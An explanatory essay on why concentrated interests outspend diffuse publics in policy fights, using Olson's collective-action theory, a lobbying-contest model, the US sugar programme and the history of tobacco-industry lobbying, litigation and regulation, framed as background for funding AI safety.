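# Why public-goods causes are outspent in policy debates: concentrated gains, diffuse costs, and the funding of AI safety

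## Why a few large gainers out-organise many small losers

Many policies help a few people a great deal and cost everyone else a little. A tariff on an imported product raises the income of the few domestic firms that make it and adds a few dollars a year to the bills of everyone who buys it. Legislatures adopt policies like this, and keep them for decades, even when the buyers together lose more than the firms gain. The same imbalance works against rules that would protect the public. A limit on a pollutant helps everyone slightly and costs a few companies a lot, so the companies tend to outspend the public in the debate over it.

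Economists and political scientists have studied why a few large gainers out-organise many small losers since the 1960s. Their explanation depends on who has a reason to pay for a campaign, so it would hold even if officials were honest and voters were well informed. It is relevant to AI safety work (research, testing and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whoever pays for it) because a few companies stand to earn very large sums from AI, while nearly everyone would benefit from avoiding a disaster.

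A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. Street lighting is the usual example. Free riding means leaving others to pay for a benefit that one will receive anyway. A protective rule, meaning a law, treaty or regulation intended to reduce a harm to the general public, is a public good because nobody can reserve its benefits, such as cleaner air, for the people who donated to the campaign for it. An interest is concentrated when each of a few holders has a stake large enough to be worth spending money to defend. It is diffuse when so many people share the stake that no individual gains by paying to defend it, however large the total.

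A tariff is a public good for the producers it protects. A steel tariff, for example, raises the price for every steelmaker, including those that gave nothing to the lobbying. Firms therefore have the same temptation to free ride as citizens do, and a theory of lobbying has to explain why it badly hampers citizens' efforts to organise but barely affects those of firms.

### Olson's argument

The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto gave the main explanation early in the twentieth century. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, quote his example of a measure that takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one person. The one person will work hard for the measure and the thousand will barely resist, so it will probably pass.

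Mancur Olson, an American economist, turned this into a general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that whether people organise to pursue a shared interest depends on each member's own costs and gains. Many political scientists of the time had assumed that groups pursue shared interests much as individuals pursue private ones. Suppose a campaign costs C, success would be worth V to the group, and one member's share of that value is F. The member would gain F × V from success. If that is more than C, the member does best to pay for the entire campaign, even if nobody else contributes.

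Suppose a campaign costs $10 million and the policy it promotes is worth $100 million. A firm that would collect 40% of the benefit gains $40 million, pays the $10 million, and comes out $30 million ahead. It has reason to fund the campaign even if its competitors benefit without paying. If the same $100 million is instead divided among a million people, each gains $100. None of them will spend $10 million to gain $100, and none has much reason to give even $10, although $10 from each would cover the bill and leave everyone $90 better off. A $10 gift is a millionth of the budget, and if it raises the chance of success by a millionth, it is worth a hundredth of a cent to the giver.

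Olson called a group "privileged" if one member's own gain covers the whole cost, and "latent" if the group is so large that no one notices whether any given member has paid. In an intermediate group, no member would pay alone, but the members are few enough to watch one another, so each can agree to pay if the others do. An industry with five large firms is usually privileged or intermediate, while sugar consumers and people who breathe the air are latent groups.

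Even a privileged group buys too little of what it wants. The largest member stops spending once another dollar would return less than a dollar to that member, ignoring the benefit to everyone else. The smaller members then have no reason to add more. Olson noted the odd result that the small members of such groups exploit the large ones.

Olson had to explain why large organised groups such as trade unions, farm lobbies and medical associations exist. His explanation was that they use selective incentives, which are benefits that only members receive or penalties that fall only on non-members. American farmers joined the Farm Bureau partly for its insurance and co-operatives, doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for its journal and its help with malpractice suits, and many unions could make membership a condition of the job. Lobbying was a by-product that these organisations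 funded with income from their other activities. A cause that can offer its supporters only the public good has no such income.

Olson summed up the theory as "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests", but this claim about size is its weakest part. The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell argued that the claim is plausible at first sight but does not survive close technical analysis. Much depends on whether the good costs more when more people enjoy it. If a law costs the same to win for a thousand beneficiaries as for a million, extra beneficiaries take nothing away from anyone, and a bigger group is more likely to include somebody rich or keen enough to pay. On this view, the size of the largest stakes matters much more than the number of beneficiaries. A simple model of a lobbying contest illustrates this with numbers.

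### A lobbying contest with numbers

Suppose an industry and the public are on opposite sides of a policy fight. The industry's side spends X in total, the public's side spends Y, and the industry wins with probability X/(X+Y). Each member of a side decides separately how much to spend, and a dollar helps that side equally whichever member spends it.

Consider a member of the industry's side for whom victory is worth s. One more dollar raises the chance of winning by Y/(X+Y)², so the dollar brings in s × Y/(X+Y)² on average. The member should keep adding dollars until that figure falls to one dollar. But members with different stakes cannot all be at that point together. When the member with the largest stake has just stopped, an extra dollar from anyone with a smaller stake would return less than a dollar, so everyone else gives nothing. The same reasoning applies on the public's side. Call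 the largest individual stakes on the two sides a and b. The two stopping conditions are

aY/(X+Y)² = 1 and bX/(X+Y)² = 1,

and together they give

X = a²b/(a+b)², Y = ab²/(a+b)², X/Y = a/b.

The industry wins with probability a/(a+b).

The economist Kyung Hwan Baik published this approach in 1993, in a paper available in a later printing as Baik (2001), *Effort Levels in Contests*. Lee and Song, in *Optimal Group Contest*, describe his result as extreme free riding, because only the members with the highest stake on each side contribute. Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, derive the same closed form when some members of each group want their own group to lose and can work against it, provided sabotage is not too effective. For simplicity, they also assume that each group has a single top-stake member. If five firms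 tie for the top stake, together they spend what one would have spent, but the model does not determine how they divide that spending.

Now suppose that five firms each have $1 billion at stake and 100 million people on the other side each have $200 at stake. The public's total stake is $20 billion, four times the industry's, but the formulas do not include this total. The table shows the outcome in this case and under two changes to the public's side.

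| Who opposes the industry | Largest single stake against it | Industry spends | Opponents spend | Industry's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million people, each deciding alone | $200 | about $200 | less than a cent | all but certain |
| The same people plus one business | $500 million | about $222 million | about $111 million | 2 in 3 |
| The same people acting as one | $20 billion | about $45 million | about $907 million | 1 in 21 |

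In the first row, the industry loses about once in five million contests, at a cost of about $200. In the last row, the people win nearly every time, for about $9 each. The difference between those rows is the free-rider problem. Everyone would gladly contribute $9 if everyone else did, but nobody has a reason to contribute alone.

The middle row matters most for what follows. It adds one business with an opposing stake, meaning money it would gain, or stop losing, if the protective rule passes. That stake is $500 million, a fortieth of what the public has at risk, but it raises the industry's spending about a millionfold and lowers the industry's chance of winning.

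Total spending in the model is ab/(a+b), which is always less than the smaller of the two top stakes. A small total in lobbying disclosures can therefore mean that one side did not take part, and not necessarily that little was at stake or that the two sides were evenly matched and unconcerned. Heavy spending by an industry is a sign that it faces an opponent with money.

The middle row also shows the risk of relying on a business ally. An industry firm that was almost certain of its $1 billion now expects to keep about $444 million after its spending, if it bears the whole cost, so the opponent's arrival has cost it $556 million. The opponent expects to net only about $56 million from the fight. A deal, such as an exemption or a subsidy, that gives the opponent more than $56 million and costs the industry firm less than $556 million would satisfy both businesses and leave the public with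 the outcome in the first row.

### What the model leaves out

The $200 is best read as "very little compared with what is at stake", not as a forecast. The model has no minimum price for a campaign, so a side that spends a few dollars against an opponent that spends nothing is almost sure to win. A real industry has to pay at least for a lobbyist and some lawyers. The model also gives no advantage to the side that current law favours, and it assumes that money affects outcomes, which is a separate empirical question.

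Voting is probably the most important protection that diffuse interests have, because a legislator who faces 100 million angry people has a reason to listen to them whatever their lobbying budget. But it works only for the few issues that people notice. Each voter has to judge hundreds of policies with a single vote, and a $200 loss hidden in prices will seldom decide how they cast it.

People also give money to causes from which they expect no personal gain. The model leaves these donations out, and laboratory evidence suggests that it underestimates contributions even in games played for cash. Sheremeta (2011), in *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*, had groups compete for a prize that one member of each group valued highly and the other two valued less. When individual contributions were added together, as in the model above, every type of player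 spent significantly more than the theory predicts, including those who should have spent nothing. In the experiments of *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, groups of up to 100 people provided a public good about as well as small groups did, even though one person's contribution made almost no difference. This counts against Olson's argument that large groups are worse at providing public goods. But people in an experiment know that they are in a group and what they could achieve together, while most of a hundred million sugar buyers know neither.

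Esteban and Ray found a more technical gap. The contest above assumes that a contributor's thousandth dollar is no harder to give than the first. If each further dollar or hour is harder to give than the last, almost anyone will give something, because a small first contribution is so easy, and a very large number of small contributions can outweigh a few large ones. Esteban and Ray measure how steeply the difficulty rises by the elasticity of marginal cost, which is the percentage by which the cost of one more unit of effort rises when effort rises by 1%. If the elasticity is one or more (at one, cost grows with the square of the contribution), the larger of two groups competing for comparable prizes has the better chance of winning, even when its members must divide the prize among themselves. Each member of the larger group gives less, but the group gives more in total. This also holds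 at a lower elasticity, provided that the share of each member's benefit that does not shrink as the group grows is at least one minus the elasticity.

The effect can be large. If firms and citizens in the running example face the same quadratic costs, the ratio of the two sides' efforts becomes the square root of the ratio of their *total* stakes. The public has $20 billion at stake and the five firms have $5 billion, so the public puts in twice as much effort and wins two times in three. With the same stakes under flat costs, the industry was nearly certain to win.

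The outcome therefore depends on which cost curve is realistic for each group. The cost of contributing more rises for a volunteer, who has a job and only 24 hours in the day, but stays roughly flat for a corporation with a large cash reserve, which can find the second million dollars about as easily as the first. Esteban and Ray draw a similar distinction. They expect battles over benefits for people on low incomes to produce large groups, while rich groups fighting over taxes or tariffs can substitute money for effort and tend to form small, narrow lobbies. Their result is more encouraging for a cause that can run on petitions and small donations than for one that needs expensive specialists from the beginning. It also assumes that the very first cent of effort is free. In practice, somebody must first find the hundred million people, explain the issue and collect the money, and whoever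 does this faces Olson's problem again.

### Who gains and who pays

Olson's theory covers fights between a concentrated interest and a diffuse one, but not every policy produces such a fight. The political scientist James Q. Wilson distinguished four kinds of politics, based on whether a policy's benefits and costs each fall on a few people or on many.

Wilson used the term client politics for policies that benefit a few people at the expense of many, such as tariffs, farm subsidies and licences that keep competitors out. Interest-group politics arises when the gains and the costs both fall on small groups, as when employers and unions fight over labour law, and both sides hire lobbyists. Majoritarian politics arises when both are spread widely, as with a state pension scheme, and public opinion and party ideas then matter more than organised pressure. Most protective rules benefit many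 people a little and cost a few people a lot. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics, because such a rule tends to pass only if somebody, such as a campaigner, an ambitious legislator or a journalist reporting a scandal, takes up the cause and persuades a public that would not have organised itself.

In the contest model, client politics and entrepreneurial politics are the same game. One side has a large top stake and the other a tiny one, so the industry wins whether it is asking for a favour or resisting a burden. Wilson's category of entrepreneurial politics exists because the industry sometimes loses. In the 1960s and 1970s, for example, the United States passed car-safety and clean-air laws over the objections of large companies. The model cannot explain these laws, because it predicts that the industry will lose only once in five million tries, but it can explain why such victories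 needed unusual people or events. It also suggests that a protective rule can pass if some business acquires an opposing stake, which turns the fight into interest-group politics with money on both sides.

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can hand out subsidies, keep new competitors away and support prices. In return, an organised industry can supply the votes and money that politicians need. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces one link in this argument to Olson: the compact group of producers solves its collective action problem and the consumers do not. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler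 never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though people now associate the idea with him.

Stigler's "as a rule" is too strong. A ProMarket essay for the article's fiftieth anniversary puts this overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, while still calling it worth reading. Stigler's theory explains licensing boards and price supports well, but it has difficulty explaining rules that the regulated companies spent years trying to stop, unless some other business sought those rules for its own benefit.

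Gary Becker, also at Chicago, replied in 1983 that competition between pressure groups limits the damage. Transferring a dollar from one group to another creates waste, because people change what they buy and produce to avoid the tax or collect the subsidy. As the waste grows, the losers lose more for each dollar the winners receive, so the losers should push back harder, while the winners have less to fight for. Very wasteful favours ought to shrink or be replaced by less wasteful ones, and a policy that raises total income starts with an advantage.

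Becker's argument is sound if the losers are already pushing back. But in the example with 100 million people, doubling each person's loss from $200 to $400 raises their combined spending from a small fraction of a cent to a slightly larger one. His check on the gainers requires someone on the losing side who is big enough to oppose them. Becker recognised part of this, and expected successful groups to be small relative to the groups that pay for their subsidies.

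In 1983, Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked on regulation inside the US government, described how public-spirited and commercial interests can combine. His example was the ban on Sunday liquor sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for it. Bootleggers wanted to keep the ban because they profited when their legal competitors closed for a day each week. The two groups didn't need to like each other or even talk to support the same law.

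People often use Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to suggest, sometimes correctly, that one group's moral cause is a front for another's profits. In the contest model, the Baptists also benefit from the bootleggers' support, which corresponds to the $500 million business in the middle row of the table. But the bootleggers want a particular version of the law. They had good reason to support a ban on Sunday *sales* by licensed shops, but none to support better enforcement against bootleggers.

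### The US sugar programme

American sugar policy has been a standard example of this for decades, and official figures on it are available. Its current structure dates from a 1981 farm law. *Sugar Program* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains how it works. The Department of Agriculture lends money to sugar processors, with their sugar as collateral. If the market price falls too low, a processor can hand over the sugar and keep the money, which puts a floor under the price. To avoid accumulating sugar, the government limits supply by restricting how much domestic processors may sell and by taxing imports. A fixed quantity of foreign raw sugar enters at a duty of about 0.7 cents a pound, and most of the rest is charged over 15 cents a pound. Mexican sugar comes in under separate agreements that set minimum prices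 and maximum quantities.

In 2022 refined beet sugar sold wholesale for 52.3 cents a pound in the United States, against a world price of 24.2 cents. The US sugar programme does not cause all of the difference, since transport costs differ and the world price would rise if Americans bought more abroad. The most recent estimate GAO found was that the programme itself raised the price of imported refined sugar by 55%.

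According to the studies that GAO reviewed, growers gain between $1.4 billion and $2.7 billion a year. Sugar users, including food companies and households, lose between $2.5 billion and $3.5 billion. The net loss to the economy is about $1 billion. There are about 14,000 sugar farms, so the average gain is $100,000 to $190,000 per farm. Final consumers lose an average of about $3 to $10 each. These numbers are rough, and some of the underlying studies are more than twenty years old, but no plausible revision would come close to closing the gap between the gain per farm and the loss per consumer.

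The gain is more concentrated than the average suggests. The largest 1% of farms, about 140, planted a quarter of the acreage in 2022. If the benefit is proportional to acreage, each of those farms gains between $2.5 million and $4.8 million a year, which is ample reason to hire a lobbyist. The benefit has been even more concentrated among cane farms. GAO's *Sugar Program* (1993) estimated that 17 cane farms received about 58% of the benefit to cane growers.

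The American Sugar Alliance, which represents growers, disputes this picture. It says that the policy protects American farmers from a world market distorted by foreign subsidies, and that it has cost taxpayers nothing over the past ten years. The first claim has some support, since GAO cites an OECD finding that sugar is the most heavily supported farm product worldwide. The second is compatible with the costs described above, because buyers pay them through higher prices. Those costs don't appear in the federal budget, and few of the people who pay them know that they do. The government has since added direct payments. USDA's *Trump administration announces assistance for sugar farmers impacted by unfair market disruptions* (2026) set out $150 million in one-time payments to growers and a further $89.1 million in disaster aid for beet producers, and described a recent rise in loan rates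 as the first meaningful one in 40 years. The programme continues into the 2027 fiscal year, as Vaagen (2026) reported in *USDA Announces FY 2027 Sugar Program Details*.

The political pressure against inefficient transfers that Becker described has had little effect here. At the middle of GAO's ranges, the economy loses roughly 50 cents for every dollar that growers gain, and the arrangement has lasted more than forty years.

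Sugar is nonetheless an imperfect example of client politics, because the growers do have a business opponent. Food Business News reported that the Sweetener Users Association, which represents food and beverage manufacturers, said GAO's 2023 findings confirmed that the policy needs modernising. GAO estimated that manufacturers could lose up to $1.8 billion a year, as much as many estimates of the growers' total gain. Under the model, losses that large should lead to an expensive fight that the growers often lose.

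The growers most likely keep winning because manufacturers lose less from sugar support than the $1.8 billion estimate, which assumes that they absorb the higher cost. Manufacturers told GAO that they pass most of it on to their customers, so much of the loss is spread among those customers at $3 to $10 a head. A company that can charge more for its biscuits loses only the sales that the higher price drives away. Some confectioners have also moved production to Canada or Mexico, where sugar is cheaper, so they have less to gain from changing the law. The growers can neither pass on their losses nor move. They also benefit because Congress renews sugar support inside large farm bills that many members need for other reasons.

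## Tobacco: how the industry delayed regulation and what ended the delay

Food manufacturers opposed the sugar growers, but the American cigarette industry had no business opponent of any size for about forty years after scientists published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Smokers and their families bore the harm, and hardly any company stood to gain from preventing it. This changed in the 1990s, when law firms working for a share of the damages and state governments that had paid smokers' medical bills began to claim very large sums from the industry.

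### The evidence and the agreement of 1953

Two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, linked smoking to lung cancer in print in 1939, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. Stronger evidence came in 1950, when researchers in the United States and Britain asked lung-cancer patients and other hospital patients about their smoking and found many more heavy smokers among those with cancer. In 1953 another American team caused tumours in mice by painting their skin with tar condensed from cigarette smoke.

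On 15 December 1953 the heads of all but one of the major cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They feared for the industry's survival, according to PBS's *A Council of War*. They hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, whose founder, John W. Hill, convinced them that funding science was better than shunning it. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. The companies wrote that they believed their products were not injurious to health, and they promised to pay for research by scientists of national repute. They founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to fund this research, and it later became the Council for Tobacco Research.

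The executives also agreed that no company would suggest its own cigarettes were less risky than anyone else's. *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (D.C. Circuit, 2009) draws this from the public relations firm's planning memo. The agreement removed the most likely source of opposition from anyone with a financial stake. A company with a cigarette that was safer, or that smokers believed was safer, could have made money by advertising how dangerous the other brands were. The companies did compete over filters and low-tar brands, which they sold to reassure worried smokers. But for four decades none of them told the public plainly that smoking causes cancer.

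### What the companies knew

The fullest account of the strategy comes from a case the US government brought in 1999 under the federal racketeering law, which allows civil suits against organisations that commit repeated fraud. The trial judge, Gladys Kessler, heard nine months of evidence and admitted almost 14,000 exhibits. In 2006 she ruled that the companies had run an illegal enterprise to deceive smokers, falsely denying that smoking causes disease, that nicotine is addictive and that they marketed to young people, and suppressing research and documents.

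The companies called the link between smoking and disease an "open question" for more than forty years. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, found that scientists did not reach a consensus until 1964, when the Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health official, published a report on smoking. An honest company might therefore have called the question open in 1954. But these companies had already documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke when they published the Frank Statement that year, and they kept calling the question open for decades after 1964.

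*Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a Department of Justice brief to the Supreme Court, quotes a senior Philip Morris executive who wrote that the industry's strategy would "give smokers a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking". An internal British American Tobacco note described one of the industry's international committees as doing research "aimed at throwing up a smoke screen". The brief presents one party's case, but its quotations come from the trial record, and the companies' lawyer told the appeals court that the companies were not challenging any finding of fact.

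Much of the money went through organisations that looked independent. Company lawyers directed some of the research funded by the Council for Tobacco Research and related accounts, and the companies then cited the results as the work of disinterested scientists. For research on second-hand smoke, they created a separate Center for Indoor Air Research, partly to hide their involvement. The historian Brandt (2012) argues in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* that the campaign depended on such conflicts between industry and universities.

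Kessler rejected part of the government's case, finding no proof that the companies had deliberately held back designs for less hazardous cigarettes. The government also failed to recover the industry's past profits, because the appeals court ruled during the trial that the racketeering law did not allow it. The companies had to stop using words such as "light" and to publish corrections. The first corrections appeared in November 2017, after eleven years of appeals (Rotman, Ballweg and Gray, 2022, *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying, contributions, meals, and gifts*).

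### Why doubt was cheap

The tobacco industry only had to give people a reason to wait, not persuade them that smoking was safe. That was enough for smokers who would rather not quit and legislators who would rather not vote on the matter. Each year of waiting meant another year of cigarette sales, so the companies could succeed with a much weaker case than their critics needed.

The tobacco companies could also share costs. According to the Department of Justice, they paid more than $600 million over four decades to the Tobacco Institute, which spoke for them publicly. That averages about $15 million a year, or 0.03% of the industry's size, which the Los Angeles Times (1998) put at $50 billion. The comparison is rough because the industry was smaller in earlier decades and the Institute was only one of several joint bodies, but even ten times that share would be small.

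Governments, universities and charities paid for the research on the harm from smoking. Using that research in advertisements, lobbying and expert testimony cost extra, and nobody could earn that money back. The American Cancer Society and other health charities did most of this work. They helped to persuade the Kennedy administration to commission what became the Surgeon General's report, but their donors gave mainly for research and patient care. The American Medical Association was large enough to help, but in 1964 it accepted $10 million from cigarette companies for a research programme on smoking.

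Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets in 1965. The same law stopped states from requiring stronger ones and, for several years, kept federal regulators from requiring warnings in advertisements. The limit on states was an early example in tobacco policy of preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject.

In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that stations carrying cigarette advertisements must also give free airtime to the case against smoking, which briefly gave the industry's opponents the equivalent of a large advertising budget. Cigarette consumption per person fell in each of the next few years. When a ban on broadcast cigarette advertising took effect in January 1971, most of the free messages disappeared too, and consumption rose again for a while. Other things also changed in those years, so this evidence is only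 suggestive, but it fits the idea that the industry's message had worked partly because so few people heard a reply.

### How lawsuits turned a diffuse harm into large claims

Lung cancer victims could do little individually, although each had far more at stake than a few dollars on the price of sugar, and Olson's reasoning might have predicted that they would act. Smokers began suing in 1954, but *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*, from the US health department (HHS), dates the first deep effect of lawsuits on tobacco control to about forty years later. The companies made each case as expensive as they could, so very few of the people they had harmed ever sued.

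American lawyers often work for a contingency fee, which is a share of the award if the client wins and nothing if the client loses. Suppose, using invented figures, that a case costs $1 million to bring and has a 10% chance of winning $3 million, of which the lawyer keeps a third. The lawyer's expected fee is only $100,000, so nobody takes the case. But most of the $1 million is spent on points that are the same for every smoker, such as whether cigarettes cause cancer and what the companies knew. If a group of law firms spends $20 million once to prove the common points, and $50,000 on each client's own history, 10,000 cases cost $520 million. At the same odds and award, they bring in expected fees of $1 billion. Pooling claims can therefore give law firms a large financial stake in opposing the tobacco companies, which no single client could offer.

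In 1994, more than 50 law firms joined in the Castano case, which sought to represent every addicted smoker in the country. A court refused to allow a national class in 1996. Similar suits followed in nearly half the states, but only the one in Louisiana reached trial, where the jury's verdict led to an order for more than $240 million to help smokers quit. Another class action, for an estimated 60,000 non-smoking flight attendants, ended in a 1997 settlement. The tobacco companies paid $300 million for a research foundation and $49 million for the lawyers' fees and costs, and agreed to support a ban on smoking on flights.

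The same lawyers' case for Florida smokers, known as Engle, fits the arithmetic above most closely. A jury found that cigarettes were addictive and caused 20 diseases, and that the companies had conspired to conceal this, and it awarded $145 billion in punitive damages. Florida's supreme court threw out the award and broke up the class, but it let former members sue individually without proving the jury's general findings again, and about 8,000 did. By the end of 2013, smokers or their families had won 71 of the 105 cases that reached a verdict, according to HHS. They faced the same companies with much the same evidence as earlier plaintiffs, but the class action had already covered much of the cost.

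State governments had still larger claims. States help pay for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, so they had spent heavily on treating smokers. Each taxpayer's share of this cost was too small to notice, but a state attorney general could sue for the whole sum. Mississippi sued first, in 1994, and dozens of states followed. Many hired private firms on contingency fees, so they had little to pay in advance. The companies had usually told juries that smokers knew the risks and chose to smoke. That argument was much less useful against a state, which had paid for the treatment without making that choice. *A Complex Achievement* describes this as a shift in focus from the personal responsibility of smokers to the corporate responsibility of the industry.

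The lawsuits also produced evidence that everyone could use. Plaintiffs can require a company to hand over internal documents, and academic researchers began publishing work based on such documents in 1995. Olson had explained farm groups' lobbying as a by-product of selling insurance, and this evidence was likewise a by-product of lawyers seeking damages. Liggett, one of the smaller companies, broke with the rest of the industry by admitting that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and it cooperated with the attorneys general against the other companies.

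### The McCain bill and the 1998 settlement

On 20 June 1997 the companies and the attorneys general of 40 states announced a $368.5 billion deal. The industry would pay for anti-smoking programmes and accept new restrictions in return for protection from lawsuits. Parts of the deal needed an act of Congress, and Senator John McCain's committee produced a much tougher bill, with a price of $516 billion. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Defeat of Tobacco Bill*, the bill capped the companies' lawsuit payouts at $8 billion a year but did not give them immunity. It also added a tax of $1.10 a packet and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more power over tobacco than the states and the companies had planned.

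The companies withdrew their support and paid for a national advertising campaign that presented the bill as a huge tax increase. The campaign cost an estimated $40 million to $50 million, compared with $10 million for the "Harry and Louise" advertisements against President Clinton's health plan, the best-known American lobbying campaign of the period. California Healthline's *TOBACCO: Senate Rejects $1.50 Per Pack Tax Hike* reported that the US Chamber of Commerce ran its own advertisements attacking the private lawyers who stood to gain from the bill.

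On 17 June 1998 the Senate voted 57 to 42 to end debate on the bill, three votes short of the 60 it needed. A second vote, of 53 to 46, sent the bill back to committee, where it died. The industry won with the support of only a minority of the Senate because it had the status-quo advantage. A law must pass many stages and its opponents can stop it at any of them, which favors whoever wants nothing to change.

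It is hard to tell how much the advertisements contributed to the bill's defeat. McCain said that callers to talk shows repeated their wording. Senators may also have been thinking of the next election. A complaint to the FEC (1998), the federal election regulator, included a press report that Senator Mitch McConnell had told Republican colleagues, on the day the bill died, that the industry would run advertisements supporting those who voted against it. But the bill had other problems. Senators had loaded it with unrelated tax cuts and anti-crime measures, as the Los Angeles Times' *Smiles in a Smoky Room* (1998) complained, and a cigarette tax falls most heavily on poorer smokers.

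The industry's escape was brief because the states were still suing. In November 1998, 46 states and several territories signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest cigarette companies. Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi and Texas had already settled separately. The table compares the agreement with the bill the Senate had just rejected.

| | McCain bill | Master Settlement Agreement |
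|---|---|---|
| Payments by the industry | $516 billion | About $206 billion over 25 years |
| FDA authority over tobacco | Broad | None |
| Penalty for missing targets on youth smoking | Up to $2 billion a year | None |
| Money reserved for prevention | $2.5 billion a year | $300 million a year for five years, for public education |
| Lawsuits | Yearly cap on what the industry pays out | States drop their claims, but individuals can still sue |

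The settlement banned billboards and cartoon characters in cigarette advertising, restricted sponsorship and some lobbying, dissolved three of the industry's joint organisations and required the companies to publish documents. The education money went to a new foundation, which spent it on the "truth" campaign aimed at teenagers. Even including the four separate settlements, the industry paid far less than it would have under the bill. If the industry's advertising against the bill is what defeated it, the advertising saved the companies far more than it cost.

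The contest model in the previous section suggested that a well-funded ally will often accept less than the public wants, and the settlement partly fits this. The states had sued for money and got it, but most then spent little of it on preventing smoking. HHS cites observers who called this the settlement's greatest disappointment. The payments also fall when cigarette sales fall, so the states acquired a financial interest in those sales. But only Congress could give the FDA new powers, so state officials could not have won them in a private settlement.

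Smokers ended up paying much of the cost of the settlement. Richard Daynard, a law professor who has worked on tobacco litigation for decades, told the American Museum of Tort Law's *'98 Tobacco Settlement* that the payments forced the companies to raise prices. The settlement worked rather like the tax the industry had advertised against, and because higher prices discourage smoking, it probably did some good, as a tax would.

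### Did donations change votes?

After the Senate vote, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids compared senators' donations with their records on the bill. The 43 senators least favourable to the bill had received an average of $34,083 from the industry since 1987, and the 50 most favourable had received $8,108, according to CancerNetwork. The gap is weak evidence that donations changed votes. Republicans were friendlier to the industry and also received more from it, so a gap would appear even if donations had no effect.

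Monardi and Glantz (1998), in *Are tobacco industry campaign contributions influencing state legislative behavior?*, asked people who worked on tobacco issues in each state to score legislators' positions, then compared the scores with official records of donations. Legislators who received more tobacco industry money took positions closer to the industry's, even after controlling for party, majority status and leadership posts. In California the link remained after also controlling for constituents' views, but in Ohio there was no statistically significant relationship.

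*Where there's smoke there's money* (Luke and Krauss, 2004) compared the votes of 527 members of Congress on 49 tobacco-related bills between 1997 and 2000 with the money each member had received from 17 industry committees since 1993. The contributions totaled $6.8 million, or $12,956 a member. Republicans voted the industry's way 73% of the time and Democrats 23%. Contributions still predicted votes after controlling for party, state and the amount of tobacco farming in the state. Each additional $10,000 was associated with a 9.8% higher likelihood of a pro-tobacco vote among Democrats and 3.5% among Republicans.

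Such findings are hard to interpret because a company gives to legislators who already agree with it, to keep them in office. Controls for party and state remove some of this effect, but two Democrats from the same state can still differ in their views on taxes or personal freedom, and the industry's lobbyists will know which of them is friendlier. Luke and Krauss also counted donations up to the end of 2000, so some of the money arrived after the votes it was supposed to explain. Monardi and Glantz used a statistical method meant for cases in which two things may each cause the other. It requires a factor that affects donations without directly affecting votes, which is hard to find in politics. Monardi and Glantz's scorers may also have known which legislators took tobacco money and judged them more harshly for it.

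The 1998 advertising campaign cost at least $40 million in about three months, nearly six times what the 17 committees gave to all 527 members in eight years. The industry evidently thought it could achieve more with its money by frightening voters about a tax than by donating to legislators' campaigns. A study of donations alone would miss most of this spending.

### Why Philip Morris backed regulation

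The FDA claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never given the agency that authority. Congress did so in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which drew on the language of the McCain bill. Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, supported the law. Its main rivals, Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed it, and critics nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after Philip Morris's leading brand.

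Philip Morris sold about half the cigarettes in the country. Limits on advertising hurt a company trying to win customers from others more than one that already has them. The law also requires FDA review before a company can sell a new tobacco product, and a large firm can more easily afford the necessary scientists and lawyers. Rules that raise costs for every company can help the biggest one if they hurt its competitors more.

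A federal regulator also offered Philip Morris some respectability and more predictable rules after the lawsuits of the 1990s. The company hoped, too, to sell products officially recognized as less harmful. When the Institute of Medicine, a scientific advisory body, was preparing a report on such products for the FDA, Philip Morris asked its committee for a hearing. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* analyses documents that later became public through litigation. They show that the tobacco companies were satisfied with the report and planned to use its regulatory principles for their own ends.

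This is close to Yandle's story of the bootleggers and the Baptists. Major health groups, including the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, wanted the law because it would reduce smoking, and Philip Morris wanted a version it could accept. The law lets the FDA lower nicotine levels, but not to zero, and forbids it from banning all cigarettes. It banned fruit and sweet flavours in cigarettes but not menthol, by far the most popular flavour. Philip Morris's backing was not enough to get an earlier version through Congress in 2004, and the law passed only after the Democrats had won both Congress and the presidency.

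### Keeping the industry out of the room

Most other countries have joined the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which came into force in 2005. Article 5.3 requires them to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines adopted in 2008 advise officials to meet the industry only when necessary, to make such meetings public, and to refuse partnerships and voluntary agreements with it.

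*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning paper for a large British tobacco company. It shows that tobacco companies knew voluntary marketing codes were ineffective but promoted them to prevent binding rules and gain access to governments. Their programmes to discourage young people from smoking, often run with governments, had a similar purpose.

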